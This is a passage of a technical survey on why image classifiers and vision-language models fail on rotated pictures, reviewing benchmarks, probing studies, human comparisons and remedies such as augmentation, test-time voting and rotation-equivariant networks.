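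For a picture of class c, the failure point is the smallest severity at which the classifier is wrong:

failure point = min { s : f(X(s)) ≠ c }

This closely resembles the definition of the flip angle, but the two differ in several ways:

| | Flip angle | Failure point |
|---|---|---|
| What the prediction is compared with | The classifier's own prediction on the upright image | The true class |
| Image that is wrong from the start | Flips when the prediction changes, perhaps to the right answer | Fails at 0 |
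| Unit | Degrees, the same for every image | A setting of the generator, with no physical meaning |
| What else changes | Corners and sharpness | Possibly other details that the generator associates with the shift |
| Precision | Depends on the tester's step, often 1° or 2° | Five severities above zero |

The share of pictures whose failure point lies above s equals worst-case accuracy from 0 to s. The tester doesn't have to first exclude pictures the classifier already gets wrong at 0.

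A more serious difference is that snow severity has no physical unit. An engineer can use a flip angle of 12° to decide how firmly to mount a camera, but a failure point of 1.5 for snow does not correspond to any depth of snow. Because each class has its own adapter, a severity of 1.5 may not even mean the same amount of snow for dogs as for lorries.

Generated pictures can also stop showing the object, and then a classifier is right not to name it. Dünkel and colleagues built an automatic filter to remove such pictures. On pictures that people had labelled, the filter removed 88% of those that no longer showed the class and wrongly removed 12% of those that did. A user study found that about 1% of the pictures in the final benchmark still didn't show the right class. Rotating a photograph almost never causes this problem, except with symbols such as digits.

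Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that the distribution of failure points depended strongly on the shift. Under snow, failures accumulated gradually as severity rose. Under the cartoon style, most occurred around a severity of 1.5. They suggest that classifiers may have switched to predicting "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet class. If so, it is debatable whether some of these cases are failures.

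Rankings also changed with severity. Under the painting style, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than its rivals at low severity but more at high severity, so comparing them at a single level would have been misleading. Another transformer, DeiT3, failed on gradually more pictures as the style grew stronger, while failures of the convolutional network ConvNeXt rose sharply at a strength of 1.5. Rankings could easily change with rotation angle too, and plotting the distribution of flip angles would show this without a generator or a filter.

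### Three tasks for models that read images and text

A vision-language model, such as GPT-5 or Gemini, takes pictures and a written question and answers in words. Its tolerance of rotation is harder to summarise than a classifier's because it can be given at least three different tasks: naming the object in a rotated picture, deciding whether two pictures are rotated versions of each other, or stating the angle. The correct name stays the same however the picture is rotated, so a model that discarded all information about orientation could be perfect at naming objects and no better than chance at stating the angle.

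Qiu and colleagues tested matching and naming with SERGE, a benchmark they published in 2026. It contains 800 pictures of seven kinds of object, such as dogs and guitars, divided equally among photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. It also has one example of each of the 1,623 characters in Omniglot, a collection of handwriting from 50 scripts. Finally, it includes two sets of English letters, one handwritten and one printed in Times New Roman.

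In the matching task, the model sees an upright picture and a second picture, and has to say whether rotating the first could produce the second. Half of the pairs match, and in the rest the second picture is a rotated version of something else. A model that always answers "no" would be right half the time, so the scores for matching and non-matching pairs need to be read together.

| Pictures | Angles | GPT-5.2: true pairs accepted | GPT-5.2: false pairs rejected | Gemini 2.5 Pro: true pairs accepted | Gemini 2.5 Pro: false pairs rejected |
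|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90°, 180°, 270° | 99.0% | 100% | 85.3% | 100% |
| Sketches of objects | 90°, 180°, 270° | 84.8% | 99.7% | 73.2% | 99.8% |
| Omniglot characters | 10° to 90° | 70.2% | 80.9% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
| Times New Roman letters | 10° to 90° | 53.4% | 95.1% | 78.6% | 100% |
| Handwritten English letters | 10° to 90° | 39.1% | 96.6% | 37.0% | 99.6% |

GPT-5.2 recognised almost every rotated photograph but missed about 30% of the rotated Omniglot characters. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models rely on recognising familiar content and struggle when only shape is available. Comparing photographs with characters is not quite fair, because they were rotated by different angles. The drop from 99.0% on photographs to 84.8% on sketches is better evidence, since both were rotated by the same angles.

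Familiarity explains the results on characters less well. English letters are far more common in training data than the rare scripts in Omniglot, but GPT-5.2 accepted fewer true pairs of English letters. It was also much more likely to answer "yes" to Omniglot pairs in general, wrongly accepting 19% of the false ones. Its overall accuracy was 75.6% on Omniglot, 74.3% on Times New Roman and 67.8% on handwritten English, so the familiar alphabet gave it no advantage. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on Times New Roman than on Omniglot, which fits the familiarity explanation, but it did worst on handwritten English.

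The smaller open models mostly answered "no". Qwen3-VL-8B, for instance, accepted only 0.5% of the true photograph pairs. These models could still distinguish the characters. When both were upright, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised every identical Omniglot pair and rejected more than 99% of the pairs that differed.

Some of the errors may come from how models interpret the question. Qiu and colleagues added two worked examples to the prompt, one true pair and one false pair from other scripts. With Malayalam characters, this raised the share of true pairs that GPT-5.2 accepted from 34% to 85%, while the share of false pairs it rejected fell only from 94% to 91%. Two examples would be unlikely to help so much if the model could not perceive the match at all. However, they did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro.

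When asked to choose among the seven kinds of object, all six models, including those near chance at matching, named every photographed object correctly. Naming was easier than matching in this set-up. The result is weaker evidence that the models can recognise a rotated object shown alone, because the prompt contained the same pairs of pictures as the matching task. Each pair included an upright picture, and in a true pair both pictures showed the same object, so a model may have named the object from the upright one.

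### Can a model tell which way up a picture is?

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked models directly how far a photograph had been rotated. They used photographs of people, everyday scenes and landscapes, and cropped them to squares because a tall, narrow frame might reveal that a landscape was sideways. They then rotated each one counter-clockwise by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The model chose one of the four angles, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

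Some photographs have no obvious top, such as a table seen from directly above. One person removed these and sent doubtful cases to three evaluators, who discarded any picture that at least two of them got wrong. The larger set has 300 pictures. A smaller set of 50 consists of doubtful cases that passed this check and provides the comparison with people. The table gives the 2025 scores on the smaller set, without special prompting.

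| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96% | 38% | 48% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |

With 50 pictures, each one counts for two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The check also favoured people slightly, because it could remove pictures they found difficult, though it removed very few. Neither point affects the main result, which is that the models almost always recognised an upright picture and often an upside-down one, but people were far better at telling a left turn from a right turn.

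A model that always recognized a sideways picture but guessed the direction would score 50% on each quarter turn. GPT-4o fits this description fairly well. When Niu and colleagues showed it only sideways pictures from the larger set and asked for the direction, it answered "counter-clockwise" for 507 of 600 and was right 48% of the time. GPT-5 doesn't fit the description, because it was right for 78 of 100 pictures on the same question with the smaller set. That is much better than its 50% average on the two quarter turns when all four answers were available. Niu and colleagues found that GPT-5 also confused sideways pictures with upright or upside-down ones.

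Extra information, such as captions or depth maps, did not consistently help. A voting method helped GPT-4o considerably, raising its accuracy on pictures rotated by 270° from 21% to 86%. The program makes four copies of the picture, rotated by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and asks the model for the angle of each. It then subtracts the added rotation from each answer and takes the majority. One copy is always upright and one upside down, and the model is usually right about those two. The method needs four answers per picture instead of one, and it works only if the picture can have just four orientations.

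The multiple-choice score probably overstates how well the models recognize rotation, because real tilts are not limited to quarter turns. When the researchers turned pictures by any whole number of degrees and asked for the angle, GPT-4o was off by 61° on average and Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 89°. Random guessing would give an average error of 90°.

The GPT, Gemini and Claude models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025. Measuring how well models released later in 2026 perform would require running both benchmarks again.

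### Is the angle lost in the image encoder?

In a vision-language model, a network called an image encoder turns a picture into a long list of numbers for the language part to use. Several researchers suspected that encoders discard orientation, since they learn to match pictures with captions, which seldom mention it. Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) tested this in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, using open models from the LLaVA and Qwen families.

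They took a photograph, produced 180 versions of it in steps of 1°, and cropped each to its centre to remove the empty corners, which would have revealed the angle. They recorded the encoder's output for each version and used 80% of the versions to fit two linear regressions, which predict a quantity as a weighted sum of their inputs. One predicted the sine of the angle and the other the cosine, because these change smoothly even where the angle jumps from 359° back to 0°. They tested the regressions on the remaining 20%.

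Across six photographs, the predictions' average error ranged from 0.4° to 2.3° with LLaVA-OneVision's encoder and from 1.3° to 2.9° with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Errors also stayed below 3° when only an object or a circular patch turned against a fixed background. The complete models were far worse at stating the angle. When shown an upright picture of a dog and a rotated copy, LLaVA-OneVision answered "90°" for 149 of the 180 copies and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 142.

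The encoders clearly retain the angle, but the 3° error makes the result look broader than it is. Each regression was trained and tested on rotations of the same photograph, and most test angles were within a degree or two of a training angle, so it only had to interpolate between known views of one dog. A model that answers questions about new pictures has to recognize the upright position of things it has never seen, which the experiment didn't test. The regression also had a lot of freedom to fit the data, because LLaVA-OneVision's encoder produced about 3.4 million numbers per picture and there were only 144 training pictures.

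A further check by Gopinath and colleagues suggests that the regressions would not generalise well, because the predicted angle of the foreground patch became almost random when they rotated the background substantially. They also replaced parts of the encoder's output for one angle with the corresponding parts for another. With LLaVA-OneVision, they had to replace at least 540,000 numbers before the regression predicted the other angle, so the information about angle is spread across many numbers. The researchers suggest, but have not shown, that this makes the information hard for the language part to learn to use.

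### Predicting a turn without seeing it

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, gave nine open models a different task. The model sees only the original picture and has to say what it would show after a half turn. The clearest version uses 342 short character strings that still make sense upside down, such as "16", which becomes "91". Seven of the nine models read at least 89% of the strings correctly in both orientations, but none correctly predicted the turned string from the original more than 6.2% of the time.

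Reading the turned strings was a weak test of rotation, because an upside-down "16" looks like an ordinary "91". Text-only models, which were given the strings as typed text, also did much worse at predicting the result of a half turn than at reading the string, so the failure to predict isn't mainly visual. A low score on a question about rotation can therefore come from weak reasoning about the turn, even when the model reads the picture correctly.

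## Why do classifiers fail on unfamiliar orientations?

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why classifiers fail on unfamiliar orientations, and more than one may be right. The first is that training photographs mostly show objects the right way up. The second is that nothing in a standard network's design links a picture to a rotated copy of it. The third is that networks place the boundaries between classes slightly wrong even when the training data are balanced.

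These explanations predict different results. If classifiers fail because their training photographs are mostly upright, training equally on every orientation should remove most failures. If they fail because they lack rotational symmetry, training on rotated cars should do little for rotated chairs. If they fail because their decision boundaries are brittle, failures should lie close to correctly classified pictures even after balanced training.

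### Why convolution follows a shift but not a turn

Here is one of the small filters that a convolutional network might slide across a picture. It responds to vertical edges:

−1  +1
−1  +1

At each position, the network multiplies the four pixels under the filter by these numbers and adds up the results. The table shows the filter's output for a 4 × 4 picture that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, and for three altered copies.

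| Picture | Pixels | Filter output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | four rows of 0 0 1 1 | three rows of 0 2 0 | 6 |
| Shifted right by one pixel | four rows of 0 0 0 1 | three rows of 0 0 2 | 6 |
| Turned clockwise by 90° | two rows of 0 0 0 0 above two rows of 1 1 1 1 | three rows of 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Turned by 180° | four rows of 1 1 0 0 | three rows of 0 −2 0 | −6 |

When an image shifts, the output of an edge-detecting filter shifts with it and the total stays the same. Rotating the image by 90° reduces the filter's response to zero, and rotating it by 180° makes the response negative. Many networks replace negative values with zero in the next step. Small rotations have much less effect. If brightness changes gradually across the edge, the response is proportional to the cosine of the angle, so it falls by under 2% at 10°, 13% at 30° and 50% at 60°.

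A network can learn a separate filter for horizontal edges, but its later layers respond to combinations of filter outputs, and a rotated car produces different combinations from an upright one. The network has to learn each set of combinations separately because it reuses each filter at every position but not at every angle. Some specialised networks reuse filters at several angles.

Even the tolerance of shifts is incomplete. To save computation, most networks keep only some of each layer's outputs. If the network in the example keeps only the first and third columns, the total is 0 for the original picture and 6 for the shifted one. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, describe a network that shrinks its grid by a factor of 60 in each direction, so only about one shift in 3,600 is sure to leave its output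 unchanged.

Training data affect this tolerance too. When Azulay and Weiss cropped photographs the way training images are usually cropped, a one-pixel shift changed a ResNet-50's prediction 6% of the time. When they shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background, it did so 20% of the time. They conclude that networks learn to tolerate shifts only in pictures that resemble typical training pictures. The smaller objects may also have been harder to recognise. *Lost in Translation* (2024) found similar inconsistencies under tiny shifts in the newer models DINOv2 and OpenCLIP.

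### What position encodings do

A vision transformer combines information from an image's patches using attention, which by itself cannot distinguish the image from the same patches shuffled. A position encoding adds information about where the patches are, and *What DINO saw* describes several kinds. DINOv2 adds a learned list of numbers to each patch according to its place in the frame. DINOv3 uses a rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the relative positions of two patches. (The name refers to rotating pairs of internal numbers, not pictures.) A third kind, ALiBi, reduces the attention between patches that are far apart.

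None of these makes a transformer invariant to rotation. Rotating a picture moves its patches to new places, where they usually receive different encodings, and it also rotates the pixels inside each patch. A quarter turn would not affect an encoding based only on the distance between patches, but it would still rotate the contents of each patch. Removing the encoding altogether would not solve the problem for the same reason.

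The researchers also tested how much positional information remains in a network's output. With DINOv2, a linear formula could predict where a patch lay in the frame, accounting for about 80% or more of the variation. The test used microscope images with no natural top or bottom, so their content offered few clues to position. Transformers trained with labels or captions retained much less positional information, so the amount retained depends on the training method as well as the architecture.

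### Familiar objects in random poses

Photographers usually choose a conventional view. *Objaverse* (2022), a large collection of 3D models, notes that the subjects in ImageNet generally face the camera in a standard orientation. *Strike (with) a Pose* tested other poses using 3D models from 30 traffic-related ImageNet classes. The Inception-v3 network classified 83% of pictures correctly when the models appeared in views common in ImageNet. When positions and orientations were random, its accuracy for the median object was 3.09%. Part of this drop came from the random positioning, which left many objects far from the camera.

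The study's figure of 8.02° is a typical value, not the smallest rotation that caused an error. For each of 30 objects, the researchers took 100 starting poses that the network classified correctly, which were not necessarily upright, and searched randomly for the smallest change from each that caused an error. They took the median for each object, then the median of those 30 values. The result was 8.02° for pitch (the rotation of an aeroplane raising its nose), 9.17° for roll and 10.31° for yaw. For a typical object, the network therefore misclassified about half the starting poses after an even smaller change of pitch. These are changes in 3D pose, so they are not flip angles.

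The researchers suggest two possible causes: ImageNet contains too few unusual poses, and the networks are fragile even near familiar poses. An experiment with AlexNet supports the first, but only for objects the network was trained on. After training on difficult poses of 30 objects, its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The missing-symmetry explanation predicts that the improvement would not carry over to new objects, but the network may instead have memorised the 30 shapes.

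AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong with high confidence, but this is little evidence of a shared cause because AlexNet also got 99.7% of random poses wrong. *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) offers somewhat better evidence. It found that several networks performed well or badly on similar ranges of viewpoints, and it attributes this to the bias of ImageNet, on which they had all trained. But some views may be harder for any network because they hide an object's most distinctive parts.

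### Thirty-eight networks and three kinds of turn

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks on 17 objects. They chose objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time within 10° of upright. Beyond 10°, every network's accuracy fell, by between 14.5% and 45.5%, with an average drop of 29.5%.

Networks trained on more pictures generally lost less, which supports the upright-data explanation, since a larger collection probably contains more unusual views. But the network that lost the least, a large one called Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, was trained on only 300 million pictures. It did better than networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, possibly because its training included random rotations and slants while theirs included only crops and mirror images. A smaller network trained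 on the same 300 million pictures did no better than many networks trained on far fewer, so a network also needs enough capacity to benefit from the data.

The choice between convolutional networks and transformers made little difference. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) reached a similar conclusion for shifts that included 3D pose. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, found that the two designs tolerated changes of scale and position about equally, and that most of this tolerance came from the training data. The missing-symmetry explanation could still be right, because none of the standard designs has rotation symmetry built in.

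Abbas and Deny also separated three kinds of turn:

| Turn | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-plane | The object turns in three dimensions, revealing some surfaces and hiding others | Worst for most networks, with the lowest accuracy at 90° |
| In-plane, object only | The object turns like a picture on a wall, against an upright background | Slightly better for most networks |
| Whole picture | The object and background turn together | Better than turning the object alone for the best networks, worse for most weaker ones |

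Rotating an object in the image plane keeps the same side in view, so failures on these rotations cannot come from not knowing what the object's other sides look like. That missing knowledge can cause failures on out-of-plane rotations, which building in-plane rotation symmetry into a network would not prevent. The lack of that symmetry can therefore explain only part of the problem. Training with random image rotations was also only a partial fix, because the networks were very accurate when the whole picture turned but still made errors when only the object turned, whether in or out of the plane.

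These results come from synthetic pictures, where such views are probably more common than in practice. On frames from videos of real objects, filmed by people walking around them, accuracy was on average only 5.2% lower than on a comparable set of ordinary photographs. Walking around a chair doesn't show it from below or upside down, so the videos were also an easier test.

### Do failures remain after balanced training?

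Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* by removing the bias towards upright views. They produced about 0.5 million pictures of 3D models from 11 categories and chose the camera position, camera tilt and lighting at random from uniform distributions. All the objects had the same plain material and the background never changed, so neither could reveal the category. The test pictures came from the same distribution as the training pictures.

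The researchers then started from correctly classified pictures and searched for nearby failures. They used an evolutionary method, which needs no gradients, to try small changes to the camera or the lights within the training range. For a ResNet18, moving the camera caused an error in 71% of cases, with an average change of only 1.83% of the range. Changing the lighting caused an error in 42% of cases.

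| Network | Accuracy on random test pictures | Correct pictures with a nearby camera failure |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% |

Upright photographs cannot explain these failures, so the experiment supports the brittle-boundary explanation. The 71% is weaker evidence than it appears, because the networks had not learned the task well. The ResNet18 misclassified a quarter of random test pictures, so it is less surprising that an error was often close by. Across the table, the more accurate networks generally had fewer nearby failures. The search could move the camera as well as tilt it, so the results don't measure tolerance of rotation alone.

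Another result from the experiment supports the upright-data explanation. Networks trained on balanced data made errors evenly across camera positions and tilts, with no clear cluster in upside-down or unusual views. The bias toward upright objects in ordinary photographs may therefore explain why unusual orientations are harder, and brittle boundaries may explain the failures that remain at every orientation.

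Madan and colleagues propose that small errors in the learned boundary between classes affect many examples because, when each example consists of many numbers, most examples lie close to the true boundary. They tested this on two artificial classes, one with every number between −10 and 10 and the other with every number between 20 and 40. Networks with over 99% accuracy still had failures near almost every correctly classified example, unless the training set was extremely large. Lengthening each example from 20 numbers to 100 increased the training data needed almost a hundredfold. At 500 numbers, even 10 million examples were not enough.

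In the artificial data, the failures clustered near the class boundary, as the theory predicts. The same check was not possible for pictures, because the boundary between classes such as cars and aeroplanes is hard to define. For real objects, the failures are therefore better established than the theory's explanation of them.

### Does practice with one object help with another?

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested the missing-symmetry explanation more directly. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on MNIST digits rotated to eight angles, 45° apart, but left out the upright version of one digit. A network that had learned a general rule about rotation from the other nine digits should recognise the missing version. All three did much worse on it than on ordinary test pictures,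 and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help.

Accuracy improved when the researchers used more angles, which put the missing view closer to views in the training set. Their mathematical analysis treats very wide networks as systems that compare pictures by similarity. Such a network succeeds if the missing view is similar enough to other views of the same digit and different enough from the other digits. It fills a gap between similar pictures rather than applying a rule about rotation. The overlap between rotated 6s and 9s affects few of the digits, so the overall result still supports the missing-symmetry explanation.

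Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, found that seeing some objects in every orientation can sometimes help a network recognise other objects in orientations it hasn't seen them in. Each experiment used 50 objects, such as 50 model aeroplanes, and the network had to identify the individual object. During training, it saw between 10 and 40 of them in every orientation and the rest in only a narrow set of orientations. The researchers then tested it on these remaining objects in the missing orientations. They kept the total number of training pictures constant, so any improvement had to come from the variety of fully seen objects.

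Accuracy on the missing orientations rose as the number of fully seen objects grew, but mainly for in-plane turns of familiar views. Networks could also recognise views a small 3D turn away from familiar ones and, in some cases, views with a similar outline, such as an aeroplane seen from behind rather than the front. For the remaining orientations, accuracy was at or below chance, which was 2% in most experiments. A formula based on these patterns predicted which orientations the networks would recognise, with a correlation above 0.8 in every setting. The pattern held for convolutional networks and a transformer, and even when the fully seen objects were aeroplanes and the partly seen ones were abstract block figures.

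The proposed mechanism is that objects share features. Some of the network's artificial neurons learn to respond to a feature, such as a wing shape, at many angles because the fully seen aeroplanes show it at many angles. When a partly seen aeroplane has a similar wing, those neurons respond to it at the new angles too. To test this, Cooper and colleagues compared a neuron's average activity a at the familiar orientations with its activity b at the new ones:

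invariance score = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

A neuron with activities of 0.8 and 0.6 scores about 0.86, and one that responds only to the familiar views scores 0. Higher scores went with higher accuracy on the partly seen objects. The scores for fully and partly seen objects also rose together, as the mechanism predicts. These results are only correlations, so switching off the shared neurons and checking whether accuracy falls would be a stronger test.

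Differences in data and scoring help reconcile the two studies. Cooper and colleagues used up to 40 fully seen objects from one category, with 4,000 pictures of each, while Perin and Deny used nine digits at widely spaced angles. Cooper and colleagues also counted an orientation as a success even if accuracy was only a little above chance. Together, the results suggest that standard networks can acquire a partial tolerance of in-plane rotation from varied data, which weakens any claim that they need built-in symmetry to generalise at all. It is less clear why other 3D turns remain so difficult. Cooper and colleagues suspect self-occlusion, in which one part of an object hides another, but did not test this.

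### People can recognise rotated objects, but it takes time

People also find unfamiliar orientations harder, but mainly they just take longer to respond. In 1985 the psychologist Pierre Jolicoeur found that the time people need to name a drawing of an everyday object grows roughly in proportion to its angle from upright. Experience matters for people too. In 1989 Michael Tarr and Steven Pinker found that after people had practised with an invented, letter-like shape at several orientations, the time they took at a new one depended on its distance from the nearest practised orientation. A standard classifier does the same amount of computation for every picture, so it cannot spend longer on a difficult one.

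In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) compared people with networks. They showed 24 people pictures of 3D models, mostly rotated out of the image plane, and asked them to choose between two names for each, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some pictures appeared for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern that interrupts further processing.

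| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The selection of pictures was somewhat biased against the networks, because another network, EfficientNet, had already misclassified nearly half of the rotated ones. On the rest, the five classifiers averaged 80.0%, still well below the nearly perfect score of people with unlimited time.

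When people saw images for 40 milliseconds, they were about as inaccurate as the classifiers but made different mistakes. The classifiers called a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it from its overall structure. People had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, which the classifiers could do from its surface pattern. Longer viewing may give signals time to pass back and forth between areas of the brain. If so, people may use this extra processing to recognise objects at angles they haven't seen before. That would weaken the idea that a system that has seen mostly upright objects must fail on other orientations, at least if it can process a picture for longer.

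People don't outperform models on every kind of unfamiliar picture. *LAION-C* (2025) found that the best vision models matched or beat people on a range of synthetic distortions. Gemini's score shows that AI models from 2024 could already match people on some unusual poses. Ollikka and colleagues could not determine why, because little is known about Gemini's training. Gemini may have seen more rotated objects, or even the same 3D models, which were available online. It could also use the two suggested names to reconsider the picture, as people could.

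A more recent experiment shows how much the type of training can matter. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested VGGT, a transformer with no built-in rules of geometry. VGGT had learned to predict camera positions and the distance to each visible point from sets of pictures that showed the same scene from different places. The test používal two pictures of one object from different viewpoints and a third of another object, and the task was to find the odd one out. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0%, people scored 78.9% and DINOv2 scored 28.5%. The difference between VGGT and people was not statistically significant.

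VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage, so its advantage came from what it learned afterwards. This supports a broader version of the upright-data explanation, in which networks lack both pictures of unusual poses and views of the same object from many sides. It also weakens the claim that a network needs built-in geometry to handle changes of viewpoint. However, VGGT also learned from depth and camera position, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects from those of the additional views. Matching two views of a shape is also a different task from naming an object in a single picture.

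## Which training methods, architectures and test-time corrections help?

Classifiers may fail on rotated pictures because they have mostly seen upright ones, in which case engineers can add rotated pictures to the training set. Networks may also lack rotational symmetry, which engineers can build in. Other remedies are to straighten each picture before classifying it, which leaves the classifier unchanged, or to fine-tune a trained network to treat a picture and its rotated copy alike. These remedies differ greatly in the resources they require, and several lower accuracy on upright pictures.

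### Training on rotated pictures

Augmentation is the simplest remedy. It rotates each training image by a new random angle every time the image is used and keeps the label the same. This requires no new images or labels and little computation. Engstrom and colleagues trained networks this way with rotations of up to 30° in either direction, combined with small shifts.

They also tried a more demanding version, worst-of-10 training. Ideally, each training step would use the angle at which the network currently does worst. Training would then look for the parameters w that minimise

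average over (x, y) of [ max over θ of L(f_w(R_θ x), y) ]

where L is the loss. Finding the true maximum would mean testing a whole grid of angles and shifts for every picture at every step, which could make training hundreds of times slower. The researchers instead try ten random combinations and train on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training. ManiFool's fine-tuning rests on the same idea, with a gradient search in place of the random tries.

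The table shows accuracy under rotation alone, within 30° of upright.

| Training | CIFAR-10 upright | CIFAR-10 worst case | ImageNet upright | ImageNet random angle | ImageNet worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 24.7% | 76.0% | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 76.3% | 66.0% | 69.3% | 47.3% |
| Worst of ten | 91.3% | 81.8% | 76.1% | 73.7% | 61.1% |

On CIFAR-10, plain augmentation brings most of the improvement. On ImageNet, it barely changed worst-case accuracy because two effects offset each other. Upright accuracy fell by ten percentage points, so fewer pictures could count as correct at every angle. But among the pictures that the network classified correctly when upright, the share with a failing angle fell from 41% to 28%. Worst-of-10 training reduced that share to 20% and left upright accuracy unchanged.

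Plain augmentation may have lowered accuracy so much on ImageNet because level, sharp pictures were rare in training. Almost every training picture had been tilted, slightly blurred and given black corners. The augmented network did better on randomly tilted pictures (69.3%) than on upright ones (66.0%), which fits this explanation. But it can't be the whole explanation, since worst-of-10 training also uses only altered pictures and shows no such loss.

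Augmentation probably doesn't have to cause this loss. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks*, trained a more recent network on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Random rotations within 30° lowered its upright accuracy by only 0.2 points, and rotations over the full circle lowered it by 1.5. The task is easier and the training recipe is different, so comparing this result with the earlier one doesn't show why the loss was smaller.

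The tolerance a network gains from augmentation depends partly on how the corners of rotated training images are filled. Engstrom and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on images with black corners. Worst-case accuracy under combined rotations and shifts was about 60% on test images with black corners and about 41% on those with mirrored corners. Training on a random mixture of both gave 57% with black corners and 53% with mirrored ones. A network can evidently learn a tolerance that is partly specific to the software that rotates its training images. A tilted camera produces neither kind of corner, so engineers should test augmented classifiers on photos taken with a physically tilted camera.

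The range of training angles also matters. Zhao and colleagues' network was 74.9% accurate on upside-down pictures when trained without rotation, 79.1% when trained on rotations within 120°, and 85.2% when trained on the full circle. Even where augmentation works well, it doesn't provide proof about untested angles, which certified training aims to do.

### Voting over turned copies

If a classifier is right at most angles, taking a vote across rotated copies of an image can sometimes correct its mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues make several copies of each image, rotate each copy by a random angle of up to 15° and shift it slightly, then classify all the copies and report the most common answer. This needs no retraining, but the computation grows with the number of copies.

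Voting can remove narrow bands of failure, but it hardly moves the boundary of a wide one. In the invented example used earlier to compare searches, the prediction changes between 18° and 21°, and also at −13° and beyond. If a picture arrives tilted by 20°, the votes come from tilts between 5° and 35°. Only four of those 31 whole-degree angles fall in the bad band, so the original prediction wins. If the picture arrives tilted by −20°, 23 of the 31 angles are bad, so the changed prediction wins.

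Engstrom and colleagues measured the effect of voting only against rotations and shifts combined. With worst-of-10 training, voting raised worst-case accuracy from 52.8% to 56.5% on ImageNet and from 69.2% to 77.3% on CIFAR-10. With standard training, voting raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet from 31.4% to 40.2%, a larger gain than with worst-of-10 training, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 76.0% to 73.2%. On CIFAR-10, it raised worst-case accuracy only from 2.8% to 7.9%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 92.6% to 80.4%, probably because the extra tilts introduced errors. On MNIST, it lowered worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%.

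For the ImageNet network with plain augmentation, voting raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 66.0% to 72.4%. Part of this gain may come from combining several predictions. It also fits the suspicion that this network had become worse at classifying level pictures than slightly tilted ones.

### Building quarter turns into the network

An equivariant network reuses each filter at several angles, much as an ordinary convolutional network reuses it at several positions. Zhao and colleagues credit Taco Cohen and Max Welling with establishing the approach in 2016 through a method called group convolution. A group is a set of operations in which combining any two, or undoing any one, gives an operation that is also in the set. Turns by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group. For example, 270° followed by 180° is the same as 90°.

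The first layer starts with one learned filter and makes four copies, one for each turn. A quarter turn only rearranges the numbers in the filter, so it requires no interpolation. The layer then slides every copy across the picture, producing four maps instead of one. The small vertical-edge filter from the previous section shows the effect. Here are its totals for the same 4 × 4 picture, with all turns clockwise and negative values replaced by zero:

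| Picture | Original filter | Filter turned 90° | Filter turned 180° | Filter turned 270° | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Turned 90° | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Turned 180° | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Turned 270° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Turning the picture by 90° moves the response to the next map and turns the pattern inside it by 90°, so the layer is equivariant to quarter turns. With the single filter, the same turn made the response disappear.

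Later layers have to preserve this property while combining the four maps. Let h(q, s) be the value at position q in the map for s quarter turns. A learned filter ψ now has four slices, one for each map, and the output at position p for r quarter turns is

out(p, r) = Σ h(q, s) · ψ(T⁻ʳ(q − p), s − r), summed over all q and s

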